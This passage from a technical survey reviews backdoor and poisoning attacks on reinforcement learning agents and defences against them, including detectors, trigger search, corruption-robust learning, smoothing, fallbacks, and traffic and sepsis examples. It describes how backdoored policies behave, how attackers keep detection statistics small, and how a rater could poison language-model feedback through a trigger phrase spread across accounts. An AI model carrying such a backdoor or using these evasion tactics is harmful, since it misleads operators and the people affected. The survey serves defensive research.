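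A backdoor can make an agent's scores vary more or less, depending on whether the agent has opponents. When an agent played alone, a clean policy's scores stayed close together, and a backdoor spread them out. In a two-player wrestling game, a clean agent's scores varied much more because it had to respond to its opponent, and the backdoored agent's scores varied less than the clean agent's. A defender who treated high variation as the warning sign would therefore suspect the clean wrestler instead of the backdoored one. Yu and colleagues use separate versions of the detector for agents that play alone, compete or cooperate.

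They report that the drift is present even when the trigger isn't. To detect the drift without the trigger, the defender would need clean averages from an untampered policy, because averages from the suspect policy would match its normal behaviour by definition. But a defender who has an untampered policy for the same task could use that one instead.

BehaviorGuard also corrects the agent's actions. After five suspicious steps in a row, it replaces the chosen action half the time with the action most common at that time step in clean runs. In Pong, this raised the backdoored agent's average score from 2.1 to 18.2, about the same as a clean agent's. The replacement depends on the time step and ignores the current state. That may be acceptable in a game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but at a junction it would ignore the actual queues.

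The correction restored the agents to full performance after attacks that kept rewards in their natural range, while BIRD, which relies on unusual rewards, recovered about 64% of what the agents had lost. BehaviorGuard doesn't use rewards, so an attacker gains nothing by making them look normal. It also worked against triggers spread over several steps by several agents, similar to those in BLAST.

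Above all, the method needs a baseline that stays valid. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a new opponent or an updated policy may require recalibration, and they haven't tested attackers who deliberately keep the drift small. The need to recalibrate would also arise at a junction whenever traffic changed, because the score uses averages over all states. If rush hour lasts longer than it used to, the agent will favour some phases more than before, and the score will rise.

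### Judging one step at a time

The detectors by Vyas and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues evaluate whole episodes or runs, but an operator would like to stop a harmful action before the agent carries it out. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step as it happens. The method uses only the agent's observations and actions, so it also works when the policy's weights are secret. It requires a clean environment, in which Guo and Huang collected 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each.

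PolicyGuard fits a Gaussian process to clean episodes. This statistical model estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is, and PolicyGuard uses that uncertainty as its anomaly score. The score is low for situations and actions that resemble the clean data and high for those that don't.

The model was built for complete episodes, but at step 50 the ending is still unknown. Guo and Huang therefore join the 50 observed steps to the endings of many recorded clean episodes and compute the uncertainty at step 50 for each combination. They discard the lowest and highest quarters of the results and average the rest. Detection became noticeably worse with fewer than 64 recorded endings.

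Across seven games, the average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers in the picture and 0.859 for triggers that consist of an opponent's moves. Guo and Huang also tested the attack that keeps rewards within their natural range:

| Game | AUROC | Poisoned steps flagged | Clean steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.843 | 75.3% | 10.1% |
| Breakout | 0.864 | 79.6% | 9.7% |

With these false-alarm rates, a clean episode of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms. An operator couldn't stop the agent at every alarm, but could stop it only when several came close together. This would work best if the trigger lasted for many steps and the false alarms were scattered, but false alarms might cluster in an unfamiliar situation.

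Another experiment used backdoors outside the trained network, where a simple software rule switched to a second, harmful policy whenever the trigger appeared. Four detectors that probe the policy's responses did no better than guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.48–0.50. PolicyGuard's averages were 0.868 and 0.878, because the harmful actions looked just as unusual whatever produced them.

Guo and Huang also tested an attacker with access to the detector's model. This attacker chose harmful actions that the model scored as normal and tried to train them into a policy. With up to 40% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor didn't work. With more poison, it began to work, but the agent's normal performance dropped and its uncertainty score rose well above the clean level. Avoiding detection limited the attack, as it did for the test-time attacks that Franzmeyer and colleagues studied. The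 experiment covered two games and one strategy for evading the detector.

Guo and Huang prove that the uncertainty for a normal step shrinks towards zero as the amount of clean data grows, provided the step comes from the same distribution as those data. This condition fails when the agent keeps learning or the traffic at a junction changes. The uncertainty score is high for anything far from the clean data, so a benign shift should raise it too. Random noise in the observations clearly reduced accuracy once its strength passed 0.2 on the researchers' scale.

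### Searching for the trigger

A defender with a simulator can search for the trigger before it appears. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) treats this search as a planning problem. A program controls the agent's opponent, or whatever else an attacker might control, and looks for a sequence of actions that makes the agent fail.

Trying every sequence would take far too long, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. It tries some sequences, records how much each one reduces the agent's return, and focuses later attempts on variations of the most harmful ones. It then replays a suspected trigger to check whether it works reliably. The program doesn't need access to the policy's weights or training data.

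Chen and colleagues tested policies for two simulated robots and for a controller that assigns mobile phones to base stations. They made three versions of the controller's backdoor, one that responded to the trigger almost always, one fairly often and one rarely. They ran 500 searches per setting, each limited to 1,000 episodes. They compared their method with random search and PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second agent to find harmful sequences.

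| Policy | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-shaped robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Network controller, responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network controller, responds fairly often | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network controller, responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Each percentage is the share of searches that found a valid trigger. Searches on clean policies found none. For the four-legged robot, random search did almost as well as PolicyCleanse, so that trigger was fairly easy to find by chance. The search was harder when phones were close to a base station, because their strong normal connection hid the trigger's effect.

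Repeating a search can help. If each search has a 73.5% chance of success and the searches are independent, three searches will find the trigger 98% of the time. But some triggers may be so rare that no practical number of searches would find them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such triggers, so an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that a policy is clean.

The simulator must also be able to produce the trigger. A good traffic simulator can generate a particular pattern of vehicles at a junction, but one that represents traffic only as queue counts can't reproduce a sticker on a camera lens.

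A successful search may not mean that a policy has a backdoor, because clean policies have weaknesses too. Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial blocker that usually beat an unpoisoned runner. A long enough search might therefore find a harmful sequence in a clean policy. Chen and colleagues' clean policies passed the test, but each search was limited to 1,000 episodes.

Before deployment, confusing a planted weakness with an accidental one does little harm, because in either case engineers should repair a policy that fails reliably under some sequence of events. They need to know the weakness's origin only to decide whether to trust the supplier, or whether other policies from the same source might have the same backdoor.

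### Ratings from people

Some agents receive their rewards from people. Xu and colleagues point out that a user of such a system can deliberately give false ratings to make it learn a bad policy. Developers often train language models on human feedback, asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the model for producing answers of the preferred kind. Sincere raters often disagree, so a single odd rating is weak evidence of malice.

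Suppose sincere raters agree with the majority in 75% of comparisons. A rater who always reverses their sincere judgement will agree in only 25%, and about nine comparisons are enough for odds of 100 to 1 that this rater differs from the others. A more careful attacker might reverse only the judgements about answers that contain a certain phrase. If the phrase occurs in 1% of comparisons, the attacker will still agree with the majority in 74.5% of all comparisons, and reaching the same odds takes about 69,000 comparisons.

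The developer could do much better by checking each phrase separately. If the developer suspected the right phrase, about nine comparisons containing it would be enough. If the developer had to check 100,000 phrases, some would look suspicious by chance, so each would need stronger evidence, but about 30 comparisons containing the right phrase would be enough. If the phrase appeared in 1% of comparisons, the attacker would provide these 30 within about 3,000 ratings. If the attacker spread the ratings over many accounts, the developer would first have to work out which accounts belong together.

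Even then, the developer would have found a disagreement but not the motive for it. A doctor who knows that some common medical advice is out of date would reject answers that contain it, and those ratings would show the same pattern as the attacker's. If the developer discarded every rater with that pattern, the model would lose some of its best-informed feedback. Asking raters for their reasons would help, since the doctor could point to the newer guidelines. Account records might also help, for example if 50 raters with the same unusual preference had all signed up on the same afternoon.

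## Can an agent be protected without telling attacks from accidents?

A false queue count leads to the same bad decision whether an intruder or a broken sensor produced it. Engineers can therefore try to limit the harm from any bad data and look for the cause later. They can build such limits into the learning algorithm, the trained policy, or the equipment around the agent.

### Learning from partly corrupted data

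Researchers who study corruption-robust learning ask how much a limited amount of bad data can cost an agent that learns from it. They measure the cost as regret, the total return that the agent loses over $T$ episodes because it doesn't yet follow the best policy:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_t}\big)$$

In the uncorrupted environment, $V^{*}$ is the expected return of the best policy and $V^{\pi_t}$ is the expected return of the agent's policy in episode $t$. If $V^{*}$ is 0.8 and $V^{\pi_t}$ is 0.7, episode $t$ adds 0.1 to the regret.

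*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) gave the first guarantee of this kind for agents whose rewards and transitions can both be corrupted. The agent doesn't know the corruption level $C$, which is the number of corrupted episodes. A corrupted episode counts towards $C$ whatever the motive, and the paper's examples include both fraudulent clicks on adverts and patients in a trial who don't follow their prescriptions. Corruption early in training is especially dangerous for standard methods, which rely on those episodes for exploration and may never recover.

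In the worst case, their bound on regret grows as $C\sqrt{T} + C^2$. The first term is the problem, because each corrupted episode adds regret that grows with the length of training. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) avoids multiplying $C$ by $\sqrt{T}$, but its algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reaches $\sqrt{T} + C$ with an efficient algorithm for problems with a limited number of states. Both later papers measure $C$ by the size of the changes, so a slightly altered episode counts for less than a completely false one.

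The table compares the bounds for a million episodes, 100 of them fully corrupted. The figures omit constants and apply when the agent can lose at most 1 per episode.

| Result | Growth of regret | Total | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Lykouris and colleagues | $C\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 110,000 | 0.11 |
| Chen and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C^2$ | 11,000 | 0.011 |
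| Wei and colleagues | $\sqrt{T} + C$ | 1,100 | 0.0011 |

With 1,000 corrupted episodes, the first two bounds exceed a million, which is more than the agent could lose. The third is only 2,000. No algorithm can improve much on the added $C$, because an attacker who controls the first $C$ episodes can hide all useful information until those episodes end.

Wei and colleagues deal with the unknown $C$ by running several learners side by side, each of which assumes a different amount of corruption. A learner that assumes little corruption learns quickly but is easy to mislead, while one that assumes a lot is slower and safer. If a less cautious learner does clearly worse than a more cautious one, it probably assumed too little corruption, and the algorithm stops using it without ever having to decide which episodes were corrupted.

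Protecting an agent this way worsens its performance even when nothing goes wrong. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) tested a similar method on a bandit, a problem in which actions don't affect later situations. At the highest corruption level, bad data raised the robust learner's relative regret by 1.3 percentage points and an ordinary learner's by 2.6. But the robust learner did noticeably worse on clean data, partly because it had to compare its different assumptions.

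### Why the guarantees don't yet cover the junction

The constants that the table leaves out can be enormous. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the $\sqrt{T}$ term is at least $\sqrt{SAT}$ once its constants are included. The junction has about 38 billion possible queue counts and eight actions, so over a million episodes this comes to about 550 million, but the agent can lose at most one million. More recent work hasn't removed the difficulty. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound that contains $S^4$.

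Other guarantees replace the count of states with a measure of how complicated the value function can be. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which the outcome of each may still be unpredictable from the earlier ones. It is small for linear functions, but for neural networks it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The paper's best bound also requires knowing the amount of corruption in advance.

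Their algorithm gives less weight to data about which the model is uncertain, an idea that may be useful more widely. If an agent has taken route A 1,000 times and route B 10 times, one reward that is wrong by 10 points shifts the average for A by 0.01 and the average for B by 1. Some algorithms magnify this effect by dividing each reward by the probability of the action that earned it. At a probability of 2%, a false point counts as 50. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, identify this as the main difficulty when an attacker can see the agent's choice before altering the reward. For one-step linear problems with a known corruption budget, they prove a regret bound in which corruption is only an added term. However, giving rare data less weight also makes an agent slower to learn from a genuine discovery.

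All these results require the total corruption to be limited. Wei and colleagues point out that agents can cope with arbitrary changes to rewards with almost no loss in performance if the transitions stay fixed, but that no algorithm can learn well if an attacker may change the transitions without limit. A lasting benign shift would also make the guarantee useless. If a new supermarket permanently changes the traffic, every later day differs from the original, so $C$ grows as fast as $T$. Regret would also still compare the agent with the best policy for the old traffic.

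Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, train a large network to infer good actions from a record of past actions and rewards. To make it robust, they train it alongside a population of attackers that poison those rewards. The network clearly outperformed standard robust algorithms on bandit problems with a learned attacker, and the approach also worked on some problems with several steps. These results are experimental, so they don't guarantee protection against a new attack.

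### Planning for the worst true reward

An agent can also plan for the possibility that its rewards have been altered. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make the agent adopt a particular policy. The attacker stops as soon as that policy leads by a small margin. An alternative that trails by exactly this margin may therefore have been better before the attack, but the attacker had no reason to change the rewards for one that trails by more.

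Suppose that routes A, B and C appear to earn 5, 4.9 and 3, and the margin is 0.1. If this is an attack, the attacker wanted A and had to push B down to 4.9. The smallest change that achieves this lowers B and raises A by the same amount, $\alpha$, so the true rewards are

$$A = 5 - \alpha, \qquad B = 4.9 + \alpha, \qquad C = 3$$

for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. An agent that always takes A could lose any amount. An agent that takes A and B equally often earns 4.95 on average whatever $\alpha$ is, and no other choice guarantees more. If $\alpha$ is 3, the true rewards are 2, 7.9 and 3, so the undefended agent earns 2 and the defended one 4.95. If nobody touched the rewards, the defence costs 0.05 per trip.

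The full method applies the same reasoning to every state at once. In an example with four states, the policy the attacker wanted scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03, and the best policy 0.34. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy's true score is never below its score under the poisoned rewards, provided the attack has the assumed form. In some problems, though, the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's policy.

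This method depends more on the cause of the altered rewards than corruption-robust learning does. It assumes that an attacker changes the rewards as little as possible, but a software bug may change them by more, and an attacker who knows about the defence can leave a larger margin than the method allows for. The method also requires a finite set of states and actions. Some problems may need less protection, since *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) finds that certain linear problems are intrinsically robust to altered rewards.

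For agents that learn from stored data, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limit the influence of every transition or episode. They borrow a technique from data privacy, adding random noise during training so that changing a few records can't change the resulting policy much. If the returns lie between 0 and $b$, the guarantee has the form

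$$J(\text{poisoned}) \;\ge\; e^{-\epsilon}\,\big(J(\text{clean}) - b\,\delta\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ measure how much influence the altered records can have. When $\epsilon$ is 0.69 and $\delta$ is negligible, the poisoned policy keeps at least half the return. In their experiments, the guaranteed loss stayed within 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for an earlier method. The comparison is with a policy trained on clean data with the same noise, and noise can itself make a policy worse.

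### Training a policy to withstand false observations

The methods so far protect the learning process. Engineers can also train a policy to withstand false observations once it is in use. In adversarial training, the agent learns while an attacker alters its observations within a fixed limit. Other methods add a penalty during training whenever a change within that limit would alter the policy's choice of action. Both approaches should also help against sensor noise of the same size.

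The attacker's strength is hard to set. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that too strong an attack can make the task impossible, so the agent learns nothing, while training against too weak an attack provides little protection.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested six hardening methods, including their own, called Advis, on three simulated robots. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. Each cell shows the reward without an attack and then under the most damaging attacker:

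| Method | Running robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (penalises changed choices) | 4,903; 3,796 | 3,555; 1,129 | 6,129; 401 |
| Radial (limits the worst loss at each step) | 4,054; 4,028 | 3,487; 859 | 3,114; 543 |
| SA-ATLA (trains against an attacker that chooses observations) | 5,401; 343 | 3,261; 869 | 6,132; 222 |
| PA-ATLA (trains against an attacker that chooses a bad action to induce) | 4,294; 1,934 | 3,106; 615 | 5,781; 1,624 |
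| WocaR-RL (learns worst-case values) | 5,666; −89 | 3,317; 596 | 6,403; 185 |
| Advis (estimates worst-case returns) | 4,781; 4,111 | 2,600; 1,569 | 4,627; 2,155 |

WocaR-RL had the highest reward for two of the robots without attacks, but the lowest under attack. Advis held up best under attack but earned the least without attacks for the hopping robot. The attackers that did the most damage to one agent were often ineffective against another, so a test with only a few attackers can make an agent look much safer than it is. The five older methods took about two to four times as long to train as an unprotected agent.

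Hardening an agent against one kind of disturbance may not help with another. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), adversarial training made controllers safer under random noise but not under a learned attack. Penalizing changed choices worked better, and one version of this penalty reduced the safety cost in one task from 96.8 to 0.8. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) disturbed a cooking game by placing objects on empty counters before play began. They found that existing hardened agents may not be suited to such changes. They first trained their own agents to act in the altered kitchens roughly as they had in the original, because an agent that fails completely earns no rewards to learn from. Further training made the agents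 much more robust.

### Smoothing

Randomised smoothing doesn't change the trained policy. The software makes many copies of each observation, adds different random noise to each copy, and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. A small false change to the observation shifts all the copies slightly, so it can't change many of the choices.

If bell-curve noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the policy chooses an action in a share $p$ of the copies, then a false change of total size $B$ can't reduce that share below

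$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. Suppose the junction agent keeps the present green in 90% of copies and $\sigma$ is two cars. If an attacker changes one queue count by one car, the share stays above 78%. If the change is four cars, the guaranteed share is only 24%, so another action could win. Stronger noise would tolerate larger changes, but it would also make it harder for the agent to tell a short queue from a long one.

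Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how much two defences helped in their four control tasks. At a perturbation budget of 0.05, randomised smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% on average, compared with no defence, while adversarial pretraining improved it by 10%. At a budget of 0.2, the improvements were only 15% for smoothing and 8% for adversarial pretraining. They therefore recommend detecting large attacks and then taking a prepared action to limit the damage.

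A simpler defence averages the last few observations. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) included this method in its tests of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, with scores in which 1 is the agent's normal performance. In a spacecraft-landing task, averaging the last three observations raised one agent's score under attack from 0.59 to 0.75. But the same attack hardly affected a driving agent, and averaging lowered that agent's score from 1.00 to 0.53, probably because the readings were out of date. Another defence, which replaced suspicious readings with the last apparently clean one, lowered the driving agent's score to 0.17. Engineers should therefore test a defence without an attack before they install it.

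Combining filters may work better than using one. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) averaged the outputs of three filters in front of a fixed driving policy. An attack raised the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50, each filter alone reduced it to about 0.25, and the combination reduced it to 0.09. The combination also raised the average reward under attack from 5.87 to 18.38, still well below the 30.63 without an attack. The attacker used only one method and ignored the filters when calculating the perturbations.

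### Freezing, batch approval, fallbacks and limits

Freezing the policy prevents later data from poisoning it, although false observations can still mislead it and any backdoor already in it remains. A frozen policy also can't adapt, and adaptation is usually the reason for letting an agent learn in use. If a frozen policy starts with 20% less delay than a conventional controller and loses one percentage point of that advantage each month, it is no better than the controller after 20 months. Training on varied traffic, as Kwesiga and colleagues did, should slow the loss.

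With batch approval, the junction runs on a frozen policy while engineers train its successor on the collected data. They test the new version in a simulator and install it only if it passes. Because the test scenarios are fixed, changes in the agent's behaviour don't affect the data engineers use to compare versions. Engineers should compare each candidate with an old version as well as the latest. If every monthly update makes performance 2% worse, each may pass, but the total loss after a year is about 22%.

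If an update would save 10 vehicle-hours a day, waiting 30 days for approval wastes 300. An attack that adds 25 vehicle-hours a day would add 2,475 over the 99 days an operator might need to detect it from total delay. Preventing one such attack would save about as many vehicle-hours as delaying eight updates would waste. But the tests can miss a backdoor, and they can also reject a good adaptation to traffic that the simulator doesn't contain.

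A fallback controller is a simple, well-understood system that takes over from the agent. For traffic lights, it could be a fixed timetable, which doesn't use queue counts, so false counts can't affect it. While it runs, the lights don't respond to traffic, and whatever the agent was saving is lost. Someone also has to maintain the timetable, or it will be badly out of date when it is needed.

Hard limits restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has learned or observed. The traffic agent already has a minimum green time and a clearance interval, and engineers could add a rule that no road waits more than two minutes. If separate hardware enforces the rule, a poisoned policy can't break it. The agent could still choose the worst permitted phase every time, so limits work better against extreme events than against a steady loss. They also block useful responses, such as a very long green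 after a concert, and make it harder for the agent to discover them by exploring. Limits added only after training can cause further losses, as the *Sim2Signal* tests showed with unfamiliar sequencing rules.

### When an operator still needs a detector

An operator doesn't need a detector if a permanent safeguard keeps the possible harm tolerable and its drawbacks are acceptable. A two-minute limit on waiting works even against an attack that leaves no statistical trace. So does a frozen policy with smoothed inputs, as long as the false changes to those inputs stay small. An operator who needs the agent to adapt quickly, or who expects large false changes, can't rely on these measures alone.

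A fallback that runs only when something is wrong needs a detector to trigger it, but the detector doesn't have to identify the cause. Suppose the agent's junction has 500 vehicle-hours of delay on a normal day, 625 on a fixed timetable, and 900 when the agent acts on bad data. Each morning, a detector flags 99% of the days that will go badly and 3% of the others, and the operator uses the timetable on every flagged day. A false alarm adds 125 vehicle-hours of delay, and a correct one saves 275. Switching reduces total delay if more than about one day in 74 would otherwise go badly. Attacks on one day in 10,000 would be far too rare to justify the fallback, but if a dead sensor spoils one day in 50, faults alone would justify it. If bad days could also cause deaths, the fallback would be worthwhile even if they were much rarer.

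The cause matters again when the operator wants to restart the agent. A technician can replace a dead sensor and let the agent resume the same day, but after an intrusion the engineers must first remove the intruder and decide how much of the stored data to delete. If the traffic itself has changed, deleting those data would remove what the agent needs to learn from.

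## What does this mean for treatment decisions in healthcare?

An agent that acts on false data can harm a patient within minutes, but evidence that its whole treatment policy is bad may take years to appear. The danger depends on whether hospitals use such agents and whether the agents keep learning while in use.

### What is in use and what is research

Developers mostly train treatment agents on old patient records, because it would be unethical to let an agent experiment on sick people. *GLUCOSE*, a system that chooses insulin doses after heart surgery, learned from the records of 5,228 patients. According to *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, its average estimated reward was 0.0 on 920 test patients, compared with −1.29 for clinicians. On 649 patients from an external data set, GLUCOSE scored −0.63 and clinicians −1.02,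 so its lead shrank by about 70% even though nobody had attacked it. Its average dosing error also doubled, from 0.9 to 1.9 units. A hospital that saw such an agent's errors double might suspect tampering, but a change in the patients could also be the cause.

Other insulin agents are at an earlier stage. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a reinforcement learning method evaluated on virtual patients. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* suggests that machine learning may for now support proven controllers instead of replacing them. For sepsis, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* calls for tests on new patients before hospitals deploy policies learned from records.

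More than 1,500 medical devices with machine learning had US clearance or authorisation by June 2026. *AEGIS*, a paper on how to regulate them, notes that their models are generally locked, meaning fixed after authorisation. But in two clinical trials of phone apps, described below, agents kept learning while treating people. These agents decided when to send messages about toothbrushing or cannabis use, which is far less dangerous than choosing a drug dose.

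### A sepsis agent and its records

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Patients may later need diuretics to remove excess fluid. Suppose a hospital's agent recommends amounts of all three every four hours. It observes blood pressure, laboratory results and past treatment, and its only reward depends on whether the patient leaves hospital alive.

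This reward may arrive weeks after the decisions that led to it. If a tampered policy raised mortality from 20% to 22%, the hospital would probably treat about 2,500 patients before noticing, according to the formula used earlier for traffic delay. At 500 sepsis patients a year, that would take five years and result in about 50 extra deaths.

*TECM* (2025), which studies heparin treatment for sepsis in surgical patients, argues that rewards based only on the final result are not enough in medicine. A developer could also reward improvements in laboratory results, which arrive within hours. But an attacker might alter the records that contain these results. Lactate, for example, often builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, so a falsely low lactate result would make the last treatment look successful.

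A doctor who reviews the recommendations will probably catch an absurd dose. A moderately wrong one is harder to recognise, because the doctor can't necessarily know at the time which sepsis treatment is better, as *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* points out.

The agent's data will also change for innocent reasons. If the hospital starts to accept severe cases from smaller hospitals, recorded blood pressure falls, the agent recommends more vasopressors, and more patients die. An attacker who lowered the readings of ordinary patients could cause the same three changes, because those patients would receive drugs they didn't need. Transfer records would help to explain the changes in the first case, and a few readings with a separate cuff would reveal the tampering in the second.

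A new laboratory analyser that reads lactate 10% too high produces the same results as an intruder who adds 10% to every value. To find the cause, the laboratory can measure a sample of known concentration. If that result is also 10% too high, the analyser is at fault. If the sample reads correctly but patients' results are higher in the hospital record than in the analyser's own log, either a software error or an intruder changed them between the analyser and the record.

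Missing results can mislead an agent too. Doctors tend to order fewer tests for patients who seem well, so the agent may learn that a patient without results is probably not very ill. It would then undertreat a very sick patient whose results had been lost in a network fault or deleted by someone. A list of ordered tests would show that results were missing, but not why.

A new treatment protocol can change what an agent learns from the records. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found that learned policies were biased against aggressive treatment, because sicker patients receive more treatment and also die more often. An invented example shows how this happens:

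| Patients | Deaths without vasopressors | Deaths with vasopressors | Share treated, old protocol | Share treated, new protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mild cases | 10% | 8% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 severe cases | 50% | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The drug saves lives in both groups. But under the old protocol, about 37% of treated patients die, compared with 14% of untreated patients, so an agent that can't observe severity will learn to withhold the drug. Under the new protocol, 24% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients die, so the drug looks helpful. A detector that monitored the link between treatment and survival would register a reversal, although patients respond to the drug exactly as before. An attacker could cause the same reversal by falsifying records of who received the drug. The date of the new protocol and the pharmacy's stock records would help distinguish the protocol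 change from an attack.

### Attacks on treatment agents

An attacker must be able to alter the data before the agent receives them. Hospitals already have automatic data links that they might target. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes, patients' glucose readings went automatically into the hospital's information system to guide insulin doses. A false reading there could lead to a wrong dose from any dosing program, whether or not it used reinforcement learning.

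*Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer* (2025) tests an attack on an agent that adjusts the settings of radiotherapy planning software. The experiment ran on a computer, and no patient received an altered plan. The researchers assumed that the attacker had access to the trained network and could change each input number by up to a fixed limit. They attacked both their new agent and an older deep Q-network with the fast gradient sign method, which follows the gradient of the policy's loss for a single step.

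The older agent's deterministic policy made the gradient almost zero for every input, so the attack had almost nothing to follow. An agent can therefore seem robust in such a test and still fail against an attack that doesn't need the gradient.

Medical knowledge limits what an attacker can change without being noticed. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) applies such limits to its attacks on a system that questions patients. A simple range check would reject a body temperature of 60°C, but it would accept 38.4°C in place of 37.9°C, and that difference might change a treatment decision near a threshold.

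An attacker could also target the evaluation of a policy. Developers often estimate how well a new policy would have done from the records of patients whom doctors treated, a method called off-policy evaluation. One version gives each patient's record a weight:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)} \qquad\qquad \hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $b$ gives the probability that doctors would choose each action, and $G_i$ is the return for patient $i$. Suppose doctors gave a high dose in 5% of cases and the new policy would always give it. Each patient who received the high dose has a weight of 20, and the others have a weight of zero. In a set of 1,000 patients, changing one high-dose patient's recorded outcome from death to survival raises the policy's estimated survival rate by two percentage points. If the policy makes two such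 rare choices in a row, a patient who received both has a weight of 400, and one false outcome shifts the estimate by 40 percentage points.

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* that small changes to the data can cause large errors in many existing evaluation methods. A clerk who entered the wrong discharge status could cause a large error by accident. Developers can reduce the risk from both attacks and mistakes by checking the records with the largest weights against another source, such as the death register, before they trust the estimate.

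### Two trials in which the agent kept learning

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes every important fault found while monitoring two trials. *Oralytics* encouraged 79 people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well, and *MiWaves* aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. In each trial, an agent decided twice a day whether to send a participant a message. The Oralytics agent updated its policy every week and the MiWaves agent every day. Both used linear statistical models, which are much easier to inspect than the deep networks used in the rest of this field.

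| Trial | Fault | What happened to participants | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Agent crashed, twice | Phones used the last saved schedule | Next day |
| Oralytics | Agent lost its database, three times | Messages sent at random, with probability 0.5 | Team restarted the database after each alert; cause still unknown at publication |
| Oralytics | Server sent out schedules too early | Some participants received blank schedules | Next business day |
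| MiWaves | Agent's list included people who had left | Some participants received decisions meant for others | Within one day |
| MiWaves | Missing data upset the agent's clock | Agent used the wrong time of day for those affected | Within two business days |
| MiWaves | Server ran out of memory during an update | Agent kept using its previous policy | Next day |

Most of these faults were fairly easy to notice because they stopped something from working or left data missing. Even so, it was the trial's staff who spotted the blank schedules, when they saw that only a few participants had any messages planned.

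The agent's list in MiWaves was outdated because the team discovered and removed some fraudulent participants on the first day without updating the agent. The trial's safeguards against fraud included identity documents, selfies and a search for duplicate internet addresses, all of which provide evidence from outside the agent's data. These safeguards also mattered for the other participants, because the MiWaves model shares part of what it learns across everyone, so one person's false reports could affect the messages that others received.

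The monitoring systems would have had more trouble with false data that looked normal. Their published checks cover missing or badly formatted data, failed log-ins, numbers of messages and the probabilities behind them. None tests whether a correctly formatted value is true, so a toothbrush's report of two minutes of brushing would pass even if nobody had brushed.

Even the checks on the agent's decisions would reveal little about poisoned learning. MiWaves raised an alarm if the probability of sending a message left the range from 0.2 to 0.8, but the agent's formula already kept it within that range, so the alarm could catch a software fault but not a policy that had learned the wrong thing. In Oralytics, one check flagged participants who had received a message at all 14 decision points in a week. If poisoning had pushed a participant's probability to its maximum of 0.8, that participant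 would have received all 14 messages in only about one week in 23. Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of messages.

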